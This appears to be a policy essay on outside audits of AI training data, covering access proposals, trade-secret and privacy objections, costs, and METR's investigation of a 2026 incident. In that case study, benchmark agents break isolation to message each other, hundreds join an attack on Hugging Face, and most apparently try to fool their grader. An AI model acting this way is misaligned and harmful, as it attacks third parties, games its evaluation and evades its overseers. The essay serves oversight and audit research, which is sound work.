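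An auditor who suspects that a dataset causes a behavior needs enough computing power to train small models with and without the data. A single comparison at the scale of the alignment pretraining experiment would cost about $70,000. It would show whether the data can cause the behavior in a small model, but the result might not hold for a frontier model.

### What published proposals ask for

Most proposals for auditor access focus on the model and treat the training data as supporting information. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Stephen Casper and colleagues call for access to both. They distinguish black-box access, which allows only queries, from grey-box access to some of the model's internals and white-box access to all of them.

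At a minimum, Cen and Alur ask only for the ability to query the finished model. In a related post, Cen and colleagues compare access to the training data, the training procedure, the untrained model and the trained model. They prefer the trained model for testing behavior but still see a use for data disclosure. Regulators could require developers to explain and justify how they acquired and cleaned their data, and to describe the data's balance and origins. Having to explain these choices may encourage developers to take more care, and people harmed by a system could cite these disclosures when they contest a decision.

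In a framework from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. For limited assurance, a small team works for a few weeks and takes the company's statements largely at face value. For moderate assurance, auditors spend months collecting their own evidence. They acknowledge that neither kind of audit can detect undisclosed training runs. The materials for high and very high assurance include training data and technical proof of how the company trained the model. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered both levels infeasible, but thought high assurance might become possible in early 2027 and very high assurance late that year if large investments began soon. By their account, then, the audits available today cannot support a claim that a developer used no data beyond what it disclosed.

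*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed requests for information about training data. It describes three levels of disclosure to outside evaluators. "Dual-use" material has both harmless and dangerous applications.

| Disclosure | What the evaluator learns about the training data |
|---|---|
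| Minimal | Which topics and sources the developer excluded, which dual-use topics it included, and which subjects its fine-tuning and safety training covered |
| Substantial | The share of dual-use material, an estimate of how much got past the filters, and how common it is in each language and medium |
| Comprehensive | The composition in figures, the rules for filtering, sampling and removing duplicates, the methods for generating synthetic data, and the results of controlled queries |

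The estimate of what got past the filters is the figure most relevant to a claim such as "the corpus contains no material on dangerous pathogens". But the developer makes this estimate, and an evaluator could test it only with the controlled queries in the comprehensive level. None of the levels includes the tasks and graders used in reinforcement learning, which is a serious omission because a faulty grader can greatly change a model's behavior. The levels also lack a way to confirm that the developer trained the model on the data it described. Charnock and colleagues wrote for people who test models for dangerous abilities and who need clues about what to test more than proof of origin.

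Time also limits what evaluators can do with this information. According to Charnock and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, evaluators can read a summary of the data and adjust some tests, but they would struggle to write, check and run a search of trillions of tokens.

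Casper is also an author of both 2026 proposals, so the agreement among them is less independent than it looks.

### Developers' objections and the available safeguards

The most common objection to giving auditors this access is that it would expose trade secrets. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor with the data, the training procedure and the model could recreate the whole system, and they consider the procedure the most revealing part. Besides secure rooms and remote queries, companies could use the "clean teams" common in mergers, whose members see confidential information but take no part in decisions where it would give them a conflict of interest. An audit firm could also divide the work so that nobody sees both the data mix and the training code. This would reduce the risk that an auditor carries one company's methods to another, but problems that arise from the combination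 of data and code would be harder to notice.

Privacy law restricts who may see some datasets, and post-training data can include users' conversations. An auditor who queried the data remotely would not have to read those conversations. Brundage and colleagues report that OpenMined has tested its software with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, using secure enclaves (protected parts of a processor) to protect both sides' information. These tests have covered only small systems that were not in commercial use.

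Some of the material is dangerous. The prompts that a company uses to train refusals could help an attacker bypass those refusals, and a list of the pathogen protocols in a corpus would help someone who wanted to misuse them. Charnock and colleagues recommend accounts that expire automatically, records of every file opened, staff screening and supervised reading rooms. These measures are routine in other industries and would probably be enough for most data audits. Export controls are a harder problem because they may prevent foreign nationals from seeing some material at all.

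The replies to the objection about legal exposure are weaker. Shen and colleagues note that California's penalties for breaking the disclosure law would probably be at most $2,500 per violation, so a company that fears copyright lawsuits may find it cheaper to disclose too little. A confidentiality agreement keeps the findings from being published, but a court may still order the company to produce them. Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for auditors who act in good faith, but this would not protect a developer from liability for what the auditors find. They also propose that auditors assume the worst about companies that refuse access without a good reason, as financial auditing standards allow.

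Cost is a smaller problem for the leading companies. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit for limited assurance would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and one for moderate assurance $1 million or more. The higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. These amounts are small compared with the budget of a company that trains frontier models, but they could be prohibitive for a small open-source team. Cen and colleagues therefore suggest that requirements could vary with a company's size. Companies also have to spare staff to prepare the data and answer questions. Charnock and colleagues suggest a single liaison and standard procedures to reduce that burden.

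Companies may also want to control what auditors publish. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to that of internal risk teams. Anthropic would let the evaluators publish but keep the right to remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information. Amodei said the company could not remove a finding just because it was unfavorable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redaction decisions would be political and commercial, and that evaluators who worked alongside employees would come to share their outlook.

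### How scope limited the Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents tasks from ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Some of the tasks were impossible. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, the model-hosting site. Most of the agents in the attack seem to have been looking for a way to fool the program that scored their work.

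OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. Two METR employees and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, spread over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. The parties had agreed on seven questions:

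1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate?
7. Did the benchmark contribute to the behavior?

The investigators answered these questions in considerable detail, partly because OpenAI shared more data than it had first offered. On their first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limits of that selection, OpenAI supplied a second set of 1,196, some of which they already had. To check that the collection was nearly complete, they drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

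Auditors could run a similar check on a training corpus by drawing random batches from the training logs and looking for each document in the files the developer supplied. The check would work only if the developer could not edit the logs and the files to match.

The agreement excluded how the behavior arose in training from the investigation. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained agents to collaborate with one another in certain cases, which might explain why they followed requests from strangers on the message board, but the investigators could not pursue this. OpenAI also redacted some context about how it had trained and used the main model, a research prototype that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. The investigators could not query that model because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access after the incident. OpenAI had said publicly that agents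 were already using unauthorized message boards during training in May, but the investigation covered only June 26 to July 13.

The investigators therefore learned a lot about what the agents did but could not establish whether training had rewarded similar behavior. For that, they would have needed the training tasks, graders and saved attempts, and preferably the model. METR had described such an investigation in July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, outside researchers would run the models involved and use classifiers to count similar incidents in the training data. They might also remove parts of the data and retrain the models to see whether the behavior changed. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months.

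An auditor of training data would need to interview the people who built the filters and graders. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need access to people above all, and that a million documents are no more use to them than none. He exaggerates, since the transcripts were indispensable in this investigation. But the lead about collaboration came from a conversation, and the investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, partly to learn how the company had assembled the datasets.

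There was so much text that the investigators also had to leave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. METR could not rule out that the reading agents had lied. Auditors of a full training corpus would depend even more on AI readers, and would be wise to use a model from a different developer.

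OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. METR opened the report by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions. METR had included the same kind of statement about Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. These statements let readers tell whether the investigators object to a redaction, even if readers cannot see what is missing.

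The investigators also acknowledged that concern about future access had influenced their decisions in drafting and editing, because a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, though they stood by their conclusions. Redaction rules cannot remove this pressure. Auditors with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about being invited back, but the law would also have to give them a broad enough scope. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology, gives the example of a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.
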